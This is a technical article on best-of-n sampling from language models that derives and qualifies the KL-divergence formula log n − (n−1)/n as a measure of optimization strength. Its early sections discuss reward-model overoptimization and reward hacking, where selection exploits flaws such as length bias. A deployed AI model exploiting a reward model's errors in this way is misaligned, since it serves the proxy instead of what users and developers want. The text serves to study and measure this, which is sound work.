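# Best-of-n sampling as a bounded and measurable amount of optimization

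## Selecting with an imperfect reward model, and measuring how hard one selects

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better responses from a language model without retraining it. A program draws n responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The method is still common. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

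Researchers also use best-of-n to measure the effects of selecting with an imperfect reward model. The model's scores are only estimates of quality, and selecting hard enough on an estimate ends up selecting for its errors. In best-of-n, n alone sets how hard one selects, and the mathematics is simple enough to quantify this.

### Policies and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It does this one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call such a map from prompts to probabilities a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Best-of-n produces a new policy without changing the model, because over many runs on one prompt it returns some responses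 more often than the model alone would, and others less often. The model that supplies the samples is the *reference policy*. Developers have usually already trained it to imitate good answers written by people.

The scores come from a *reward model*, which developers train on comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or grade one on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because offices change hands. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much longer, and the comparison does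 not record whether correctness or length influenced the choice.

Training turns many comparisons into one numerical score per response. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 10 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score on its own has no meaning. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the selected response the same, as Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

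The *proxy reward* is the score from the reward model that one optimizes, and the *gold reward* is the quality one actually wants. Measuring the gold reward with human judges at every strength of selection would take a great many judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded how the gold model's score changed. The gold model is itself an imperfect measure of quality. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, since a labeller may choose a response that only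 appears to do what was asked.

### Best-of-n on one prompt

Suppose n is 4 and the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. The program samples four responses from the reference policy, independently and with the same settings, so the same response can come up twice. The reward model scores each response together with the prompt, giving 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.7. The program returns the second response, which has the highest score, and discards the other three, carrying nothing over to the next prompt.

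Even this little selection can help. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that best-of-4 gave WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering model, a significant boost with human judges. Best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, though perhaps in part because 64 attempts visited many more websites than one. OpenAI also calls the method "rejection sampling" or "reranking". Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a closely related method in which developers then fine-tune the model on the winning responses.

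### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score is a measure, and best-of-n makes it a target. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which more proxy reward brings less gold reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns a high proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what its designers wanted.

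Answer length is the usual example, and Gao and colleagues use it too. Suppose the longer response is always better in the training data. A reward model can then fit the data perfectly by scoring length, and this rule fails only for answers longer than any in the data. As a made-up example, suppose the reference policy gives a short answer to a prompt half the time, a medium one 40% of the time and a long one 10% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 3, but their gold rewards are 1, 2 and 1 because padding obscures the long answer's content. Best-of-n then behaves as follows.

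| n | Short | Medium | Long | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1.94 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.81 | 1.19 |

Proxy reward rises with each row of the table. Gold reward improves while selection mostly removes short answers, but by n = 16 it is lower than with no selection. Gold reward curves measured on real models rise and fall in the same general way.

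Excess length is also a problem in practice. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, against a reward with a length bias. The average response on one chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified training method reached comparable or better quality at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length did very little for quality.

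The bias does not always favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using concise and wordy versions of correct answers, and found a length bias in every model. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized wordiness so strongly that a concise wrong answer could outscore a correct one. One cannot tell in advance which feature of an answer best-of-n will exaggerate, or in which direction, which is a good reason to want a measure of selection strength that does not depend on knowing the flaw.

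### Why distance from the reference policy is the measure

The usual measure is how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, because the reward model's training comparisons typically involve responses from the reference policy or from models like it. Theorists build this into their assumptions. Sriraman and Block assume only that the reward model agrees with the true ordering on average over pairs of reference samples. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise treats the reward model's training responses as draws from the reference policy, which may itself be a mixture of several models. Accuracy on average over such samples does not guarantee accuracy on responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

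A rare error in a reward model can therefore be harmless until selection exposes it. Suppose one response in a thousand from the reference policy is worthless but gets a top score. In a test set of pairs from that policy, these responses spoil at most about one comparison in 500, too few for anyone to notice. Best-of-4 returns one of them on 0.4% of prompts, and best-of-1000 on 63%. The reward model and its test accuracy are the same in both cases, but best-of-1000 moves the policy further towards responses that the test hardly covered. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's weaknesses, as a shift of the distribution into regions that the preference data barely constrain.

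Distance measures exposure to untested scores, not damage. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the distance without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal.

### KL divergence and the nat

The standard measure of this distance is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write π for the new policy, π_ref for the reference policy and y for a response. Then, for a given prompt,

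KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses. The fraction is the *density ratio*: how many times more probable a response has become. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the responses that the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

For best-of-2 in the table above, the three answers contribute

0.25 · log(0.25/0.50) + 0.56 · log(0.56/0.40) + 0.19 · log(0.19/0.10) = −0.17 + 0.19 + 0.12 = 0.14 nats.

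The short answer's term is negative because that answer has become rarer, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The same sum gives 0.53 nats for best-of-4 and 1.57 nats for best-of-16. In this toy case, selection helps somewhat at 0.53 nats and does harm at 1.57.

People in the field often say "KL distance", but the quantity is not strictly a distance, because it changes when the two policies are swapped. A policy that always gives the long answer has a divergence of log(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats, from the reference policy. With the roles reversed, the divergence is infinite, because the reference policy gives answers that the other policy never gives. Measurements of optimization put the new policy first, as in the formula above, so the average runs over the responses users would receive.

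The always-long policy is an instance of a general rule that makes the nat concrete. If the reference policy gives a set of responses total probability p, then sampling from it until a response lands in the set multiplies the probability of every response in the set by 1/p and never gives a response outside it. The average log density ratio is therefore log(1/p), so the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is −log p nats. No policy that stays inside the set has a smaller KL divergence, because its divergence is −log p plus its divergence from the reference policy restricted to the set, which is never negative.

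Always answering from the best half of the responses therefore takes 0.69 nats of optimization, and halving the set again takes another 0.69. One nat corresponds to the best 37% (1/e), 4.6 nats to the best 1%, and 6.9 nats to the best 0.1%. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small number of nats can mean strict selection. Each further 2.3 nats makes the selection ten times stricter, so the sampler has to draw ten times as many responses on average to find one that qualifies.

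### What best-of-n spends, and what it buys

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from ordinary sampling is usually given as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. This is a little less than the 4.6 nats for taking one response from the top 1%, a similar procedure. The formula is not always right. For n = 2 it gives 0.19 nats, but the three-answer example came to 0.14 because two samples often tie there. One of the two questions that decide whether best-of-n works as a yardstick is how large this divergence is and when the formula can be trusted.

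The other question is whether a nat of KL divergence from best-of-n has the same effect on gold reward as a nat from reinforcement learning, the main alternative. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Over many steps, a training program samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy, to keep the model from drifting too far. If a nat had the same effect under both methods, an inexpensive best-of-n experiment could show in advance how far a training run might safely go. But OpenAI warns in its post that "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it through over-optimization.

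## Deriving log n − (n−1)/n

The formula gave too high a value in the three-answer example because samples could tie. It is exact when ties never occur, and the proof is short if we consider only how the responses rank.

### From responses to ranks

For a fixed prompt, the *percentile rank* u of a response is the probability that a fresh sample from the reference policy gets a lower proxy reward. A response with u = 0.9 has a higher proxy reward than 90% of the reference policy's samples.

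Now assume that no single response has positive probability and that no two samples get the same score. The rank of a random sample is then uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so 10% of samples fall in the top 10% by score, and the same holds for any other fraction. Replacing a value by its rank in this way is called the *probability integral transformation*. It reduces best-of-n to drawing n uniform random numbers and keeping the largest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same simplification.

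The largest of n uniform numbers is below t only if all n of them are, which has probability tⁿ. With four samples, for example, the winner comes from the worse half of the responses only 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Differentiating tⁿ gives the probability density of the winning rank:

density of the winner's rank at u = n·u^(n−1)

Ranks under the reference policy have density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio. The factor n is there because any of the n draws could produce a given response at rank u, and u^(n−1) is the probability that the other n−1 draws all score lower, as they must for that response to be selected. Under best-of-4, a response at rank 0.9 becomes 2.9 times as likely, one at rank 0.5 half as likely, and one at rank 0.3 about a ninth as likely. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, get the same density,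 n·y^(n−1), for a case where the response is a uniform random number y and the reward increases with y.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du

The logarithm splits into log n, which is a constant, and (n−1)·log u. The density integrates to 1, so

KL = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

The remaining integral is the average of log u over the winners. Since n·u^(n−1) is the derivative of uⁿ, integration by parts gives

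∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = [uⁿ · log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n

and therefore

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 2 this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same result by replacing the uniform numbers with exponential random variables, which describe waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate. The paper computes the KL divergence between the largest of n of these variables and a single one. Relabelling the outcomes one-to-one doesn't change a KL divergence, so the answer is again log n − (n−1)/n. Mroueh also shows that best-of-n attains this value exactly if the reward model gives every response a different score and the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. These conditions are stronger than necessary, because the argument from a single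 response works whenever ties have probability zero, even if some different responses share a score.

The density ratio also gives the divergence with the two policies swapped, which Mroueh lists as n − 1 − log n. For best-of-64 that is 58.8 nats, against 3.17 in the usual direction. The swapped divergence is much larger because it averages over ordinary responses from the reference policy, and best-of-64 makes nearly all of them extremely rare.

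### Why only n is left

The final formula does not depend on the reward model, the prompt or the responses, because all three drop out when we switch to ranks.

The KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n, doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, lists this invariance as an advantage of best-of-n. The KL divergence is also the same for every prompt, and so for any average over prompts, because ranks are uniform on every prompt whatever the spread of scores. Response length doesn't matter either. A long response usually has a minuscule probability, but that probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the density ratio and cancels.

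The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model either. If a program that gave each response an arbitrary fixed number replaced the reward model, best-of-64 would still move 3.17 nats from the reference policy, and there would be no reason to expect any gain in gold reward.

Statisticians knew about this kind of result well before anyone applied it to language models. The largest of n samples is an *order statistic*, the value at a given position in a sorted sample. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004), in *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, studied the KL divergence between order statistics and the distribution of the data, mainly using the probability integral transformation. Salmasi and Yari (2015) showed that for a generalized family of order statistics this divergence is "distribution free", meaning that it does not depend on the original distribution.

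With this formula, researchers don't have to estimate the divergence of best-of-n by sampling. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) compares several ways of improving summaries and reports how far each moved from the original model. For the fine-tuned models, this required sampling 2,000 texts of 64 tokens each and evaluating their likelihood under a second model. For best-of-64, it only required substituting n = 64 into the formula, which gives 3.17.

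### The missing nat

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n. This is less than log n by half a nat at n = 2 and by almost a full nat from n = 64 onwards. OpenAI describes log n in its post as a roughly correct guess, since best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, and a policy that answered only from the top 1/n would have a KL divergence of exactly log n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) writes the formula as log N − 1 + 1/N, which makes it easier to see that the gap approaches one nat.

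Best-of-n falls short of log n because its cutoff is soft. With n = 100, only the very best response becomes 100 times as likely. The density ratio is 37 at the 99th percentile, about 14 at the 98th, and 0.6 at the 95th, so a response at the 95th percentile is less likely to reach the user than it would be without selection. The winner comes from the top 1% only 63% of the time, because on the other 37% of prompts none of the 100 samples is that good.

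The average shortfall from log n is close to one nat for every large n. A winner at rank u has a log density ratio of log n − (n−1)·(−log u), so its shortfall is (n−1) times −log u. The average of −log u over winners is exactly 1/n, which makes the average shortfall (n−1)/n. Near the top, −log u is approximately the distance from the top. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 brings the typical winner about ten times closer to the top, but it also makes the density ratio fall off about ten times as steeply, and the two effects cancel.

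Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from the reference policy, the same as sampling only from the best 2.7% of that policy's responses. For large n, the equivalent cutoff keeps about the top e/n of responses, which is 2.7 times as many as the top 1/n.

### What a given n amounts to

The table compares log n − (n−1)/n with log n for a range of n. The last column gives the hard cutoff with the same KL divergence from the reference policy. For 64 samples, that cutoff keeps only the best 4.2% of responses.

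| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats | Hard cutoff with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | best 82% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | best 53% |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | best 16% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | best 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | best 0.27% |
| 8,192 | 9.01 | 8.01 | best 0.033% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | best 0.0045% |

When n is small, log n alone greatly overstates the KL divergence, by a factor of more than three for best-of-2 and about two for best-of-4. Best-of-4 moves the policy less than discarding the worse half of the responses would, so the first few samples select only mildly. By n = 1,000 the correction has levelled off at about one nat, and ignoring it overstates the KL divergence by about 17%.

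Once n is large, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, and doubling n adds only 0.69 nats. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds 4.1 nats. If responses average 200 tokens, best-of-60,000 generates 12 million tokens per prompt, and the reward model has to score all 60,000 responses. Fifteen nats would take about 8.9 million samples per prompt, and twenty nats about 1.3 billion.

These sample requirements limit what researchers have measured. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* went up to best-of-2,048, which is 6.6 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to data up to n = 1,000, then ran one experiment at n = 60,000 to test whether the curves still held at 10 nats. OpenAI describes the logarithmic growth as the main limitation of best-of-n and considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization, with reinforcement learning for larger amounts.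 The slow growth is less of a problem when best-of-n is used to measure optimization, because small changes in n make little difference. Going from 900 samples to 1,100 only raises the amount from 5.80 to 6.00 nats.

### Where the formula came from, and what its authors assumed

Most language-model papers that use the formula trace it to an appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. That paper uses best-of-n to test automatic measures of summary quality, by selecting summaries with each measure and checking whether people liked the results. While comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, it notes in a footnote that the KL divergence of best-of-n can be calculated "analytically" as log(n) − (n−1)/n. The footnote includes no derivation and no conditions.

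In their April 2022 OpenAI post on Goodhart's law, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao are more careful. They call the formula exact "as long as" the distribution "has no point masses", which means that no single outcome has positive probability. This is the first of the two assumptions in the derivation above, but they omit the second, that scores never tie, which the formula also needs. If a reward model gave half of the responses a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1, best-of-n could do no more than pick from the better half, and its KL divergence could never exceed about 0.69 nats, however many different responses there were. Reward models usually give finely graded scores, so this omission matters little in practice.

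Later the same year, Gao and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with John Schulman. Its methods section says that the KL divergence was computed analytically and cites the 2020 appendix, but doesn't include the condition that Gao and Hilton had stated in the post months earlier. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* cites the post when it gives its figure of 3.17 nats, and also states no condition.

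Mroueh lists six earlier works that treated the formula as an equality, as do Beirami and colleagues, and both lists include the post. Beirami and colleagues add that the post left its assumption "implicit". They mean the assumption needed to apply the formula to language models, though the word is a little unfair to the post's wording, which states the formula's condition explicitly. A language model's responses are finite strings of tokens, each with positive probability, so no language model satisfies that condition exactly. Using the formula anyway requires assuming that every response is rare enough for n draws almost never to include the same one twice. The post applies the formula to the 175-billion-parameter version of WebGPT without discussing in its main text whether this assumption holds there.

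## Why the formula is only an upper bound

No language model meets the condition that makes log n − (n−1)/n exact. The error is too small to measure when the prompt asks for an essay, but the formula can be several times too high when the prompt is a question with a one-word answer. Beirami et al. (ICML 2025) proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is never higher than the formula gives.

### A coin that breaks the formula

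Their first example is a model with no prompt and two equally likely outputs, in effect a fair coin. Suppose heads scores higher. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips come up tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, and the KL divergence works out as

KL = log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ)

Here h(p) = −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty about whether an event of probability p occurs. It falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

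With four flips the divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. With 64 flips the divergence is 0.69 and the formula gives 3.17. After about ten flips, best-of-n returns heads practically every time, so more flips change almost nothing. Always returning an output that had probability one half gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The true value can never exceed that, but the formula keeps growing with n.

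### The exact distribution

For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y exactly when all n samples do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. In the same way, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two different responses share a score, the difference is the probability that best-of-n returns y:

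π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In the example with short, medium and long answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the medium answer has F = 0.9 and F⁻ = 0.5. Best-of-4 therefore returns it with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.59.

Beirami and colleagues assume that the number of possible responses is finite and that different responses have different scores. Two samples can still tie under these assumptions, because they can be the same response. Balasundaram and Rameshwar cite Beirami and colleagues for a much stronger assumption, that independent samples have distinct rewards almost surely. The stronger assumption makes the formula exact, but it fails for any model with discrete outputs, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar acknowledge includes typical language models.

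### Why merging ranks lowers the divergence

The proof uses the uniform random numbers from the continuous derivation. The responses, ordered from lowest to highest score, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as long as their probabilities, so response y gets the segment from F⁻(y) to F(y). Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as drawing a uniform number and returning the response whose segment contains it, and best-of-n is the same as drawing n such numbers and returning the response whose segment contains the largest.

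In the continuous case, the density ratio n·u^(n−1) increases with the rank u. A response that occupies a stretch of ranks has a single density ratio, π_n(y)/π_ref(y), which is the average of n·u^(n−1) over that stretch. The KL divergence is the integral of x·log x over the ranks, where x is the density ratio. Because x·log x is convex (its graph curves upwards), replacing a range of ratios with their average can lower the integral but never raise it. The KL divergence is therefore at most its value in the continuous case, log n − (n−1)/n.

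The coin with n = 2 shows the size of the effect. The continuous ratio 2u runs from 0 to 1 across the tails half and from 1 to 2 across the heads half, with averages of 0.5 and 1.5. The divergence is therefore

½·(0.5·log 0.5) + ½·(1.5·log 1.5) = 0.13 nats

compared with 0.19 from the formula.

Beirami and colleagues also show that each response's exact contribution to the gap is the probability that it wins, multiplied by the KL divergence of the winning number's distribution, given that it landed in that response's stretch, from the uniform distribution over the stretch. So a response adds much to the gap only if it wins reasonably often and its stretch is long enough for n·u^(n−1) to change noticeably across it.

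### Ties, and other ways of choosing among n samples

Beirami and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible responses and that each gets a different score, and they call these assumptions "fairly non-restrictive". Assuming finitely many responses is harmless for language models, since developers cap the length of responses. But Mroueh considers it unrealistic to require a different score for every response, and this objection is strong when the scoring is coarse, as with a grader that only marks answers as passing or failing.

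Mroueh's proof needs neither assumption. It uses the *data processing inequality*, which states that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The proof starts with the exponential random variables that give log n − (n−1)/n, turns them into scores, and then turns the scores into responses. Neither step can increase the divergence, and either may lower it by merging outcomes. The proof does require that, among responses with the winning score, best-of-n picks as the reference policy would. Breaking ties without looking at the content, for example by keeping the first sample drawn, meets this requirement. The result also covers continuous outputs, such as those of image generators, and Mroueh extends it to other measures of the difference between distributions. Beirami and colleagues call the inequality the "strong" data processing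 inequality, but the proof uses only the ordinary one.

Tied scores merge ranks just as repeated responses do, so coarse scores also keep the divergence below the formula's value. The formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is an upper bound for any rule that picks one of n independent samples. A program can return a response from a given set only if at least one of its samples falls in that set, so a set with reference probability p can end up with probability at most 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. Without ties, best-of-n reaches this limit for every set of top-ranked responses at once. No other rule can concentrate probability more, so none can have a larger KL divergence. The bound therefore also covers programs that break ties by content, such as by preferring the shorter answer.

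It also takes care of *soft best-of-n*, which picks at random among the n samples, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposed the method as a way to control the trade between reward and KL divergence more finely than by changing n. Setting β to zero gives ordinary sampling, and as β grows the method approaches best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* derives a separate ceiling for it. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most

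log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)) )

This bound is zero at β = 0, as it should be, but it rises to log n for large β, which is almost a nat more than the formula for plain best-of-n, as the paper acknowledges. For n = 64 and βR = 5, it is 3.8 nats, while the plain best-of-n formula gives a tighter bound of 3.17.

### When the error is negligible

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is at most

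2n(n−1) · exp(−H₂)

where H₂ = −log Σ π_ref(y)² is the *Rényi entropy of order 2* of the reference policy's responses to the prompt. The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples are the same response, and exp(−H₂) is simply that chance. Since a pool of n samples contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, the bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs in the pool. With a million equally likely responses and n = 64, one expects 0.002 identical pairs, and the formula's 3.17 nats is at most 0.008 too high.

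A particular free-form response usually has a probability far below one in a million. If a model gives each token it chooses a probability of about 0.6, a particular 200-token response has a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴. For such responses the formula is accurate at any practical n. Stock texts, such as a refusal in fixed wording, are exceptions because they can be long and still very common.

The bound is often much larger than the actual divergence. Beirami and colleagues computed the exact divergence for sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely responses. In each case, the divergence stays close to the formula's value until n approaches the number of responses, then levels off. The table gives exact values for the coin and for 1,000 equally likely responses.

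| n | log n − (n−1)/n | Fair coin | 1,000 equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 5.87 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

With 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 64, a pool contains two identical pairs on average, and the bound allows an error of up to 8 nats, but the actual error is 0.0002 nats. An occasional duplicate adds little error because n·u^(n−1) hardly changes over an interval of length 0.001 when n is 64.

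The formula's error depends on n times the probability of the responses that win. In the 1,000-response case, the formula is 0.04 nats too high when this product is 1 and 1.3 nats too high when it is 10. A response that rarely wins adds little to the error, however common it is. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time, always in the same words, and the refusal gets the lowest score. The guaranteed bound on the error at n = 64 is then about 2,000 nats, which is useless. But best-of-64 returns the refusal only if all 64 samples are refusals, so the refusal adds practically nothing to the error.

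### When the error grows without limit

The formula greatly overestimates the KL divergence once the top-scoring response is likely to be among the n samples. Let ε_∞ be the probability of that response under the reference policy. Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 1/ε_∞, so the KL divergence never exceeds log(1/ε_∞). The formula passes this limit when n reaches about 2.7/ε_∞ and continues to rise with log n. The proof by Beirami and colleagues shows that the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is at least about log(n·ε_∞) − 1 when n·ε_∞ is large. For the coin at n = 64, this estimate is 2.47 nats and the true gap is 2.48.

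Sampling settings alone can make the KL divergence smaller than the formula's value. Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, concentrates probability on fewer responses. At temperature zero the model gives the same response every time (apart from numerical noise), so best-of-64 changes nothing and its KL divergence is 0, while the formula gives 3.17. The formula bounds how far best-of-n moves from the distribution the samples come from, and tightening the sampling settings changes that distribution.

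When the top-scoring response is rare, the divergence can level off and then rise again as n grows. Beirami and colleagues constructed a model with five possible responses, in which the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. Up to about n = 100, best-of-n mostly selects the second-best response, and the divergence levels off near log 4. At n = 100 it is 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. It rises again when n is large enough that the rare response is likely to be sampled, at around 10,000 samples, and ends at 9.2 nats. A second construction has 200 responses, of which the top three have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. The divergence rises in steps, with plateaus that last until the next rare response is likely to be sampled, near n = 1,000 and n = 100,000.

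### Short answers from a real model

To see whether this happens with real language models, Beirami and colleagues sampled from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, at temperature one on four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Two prompts were open-ended and asked for the function of a computer motherboard and three tips for staying healthy. The other two asked for the capital of France and for a sentence to be turned into a yes-or-no question. In one run, the reward was the response's log-probability under the model. In a second, it was the negative of the response's length, so shorter answers scored higher.

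On two of the four prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", the top response was common enough to make the formula loose by n ≈ 20. The formula gives 2.05 nats at n = 20, but if the best-scoring answer has a probability of one half, the true value cannot be above 0.69 nats. The results were similar with the length reward.

The paper describes the four Alpaca prompts as cherry-picked, and the rewards also increase the formula's error. Scoring by log-probability gives the model's most common response the highest score, and short answers tend to be common too. If a reward model preferred an unusual answer to the France question, the formula would stay accurate up to a larger n. The tests therefore show that the error can be large at a modest n, but they don't measure how large it is with ordinary reward models and prompts.

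### Estimating the true divergence

If the formula is in doubt, one can estimate the divergence from the samples. Beirami and colleagues propose to run best-of-n, look up the probability ε of the winning response under the reference policy, and compute

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · ( log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ) + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log( (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) / ε )

d_n treats the winner as the best possible response and everything below it as continuous. The first term is the integral from the continuous derivation, cut off at rank 1−ε. The second is the contribution of the ranks above 1−ε, merged into one response. If ε is tiny, d_n is the same as the log n formula. For the coin, ε is always one half. At n = 4, d_n is 0.50 nats, between the true 0.46 and the log n formula's 0.64. At n = 64 it is 0.69, correct to two decimals.

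Computing d_n requires the reference policy's probability for a complete response, at the settings used for sampling. Anyone who runs the model can get this probability, but a service that returns only text does not provide it. The estimate also varies from run to run, especially when a rare high-scoring response appears in some pools and not in others. Each value lies between 0 and the log n formula, so for n = 64 the standard deviation is at most 1.6 nats. Averaging M runs divides the standard deviation by √M, so reducing it to 0.1 nats may take up to about 250 runs. Beirami and colleagues give a much smaller requirement, proportional to log n and to the logarithm of the desired accuracy, but ordinary averaging does not converge that fast.

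The theory behind the estimator is incomplete. Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n(ε_∞), computed with the probability of the best possible response, is at least the true divergence, but that response is unknown in practice. They conjecture that d_n is also an upper bound on average when computed with the probability of the actual winner. This is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated examples. A simpler estimate, log((1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε), is provably an upper bound on average. It works well for common responses, but for rare ones it gives log n, which is almost a nat too high. Since log n − (n−1)/n is also a proven upper bound, a cautious researcher can compute both and take the smaller.

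A newer estimator, from Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis's *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), doesn't need response probabilities. It uses the selection weights of soft best-of-n, which are the probabilities of picking each of the n samples. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of these weights, and they prove that its average over pools is never below the true KL divergence. In an artificial case with eight possible responses, where the divergence could be computed exactly, the estimate tracked it closely, while the upper bound from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* stayed the same whether the high rewards went to common responses or rare ones.

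Plain best-of-n is the limit of large β. If k samples in the pool tie for the top score, each gets weight 1/k and the estimate becomes log(n/k). Without ties the estimate is log n, so the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is tighter. With many ties the estimate is very good. For the coin at n = 64, it averages 0.70 nats, and computing it only requires counting the samples with the top score.

### What follows for best-of-n curves

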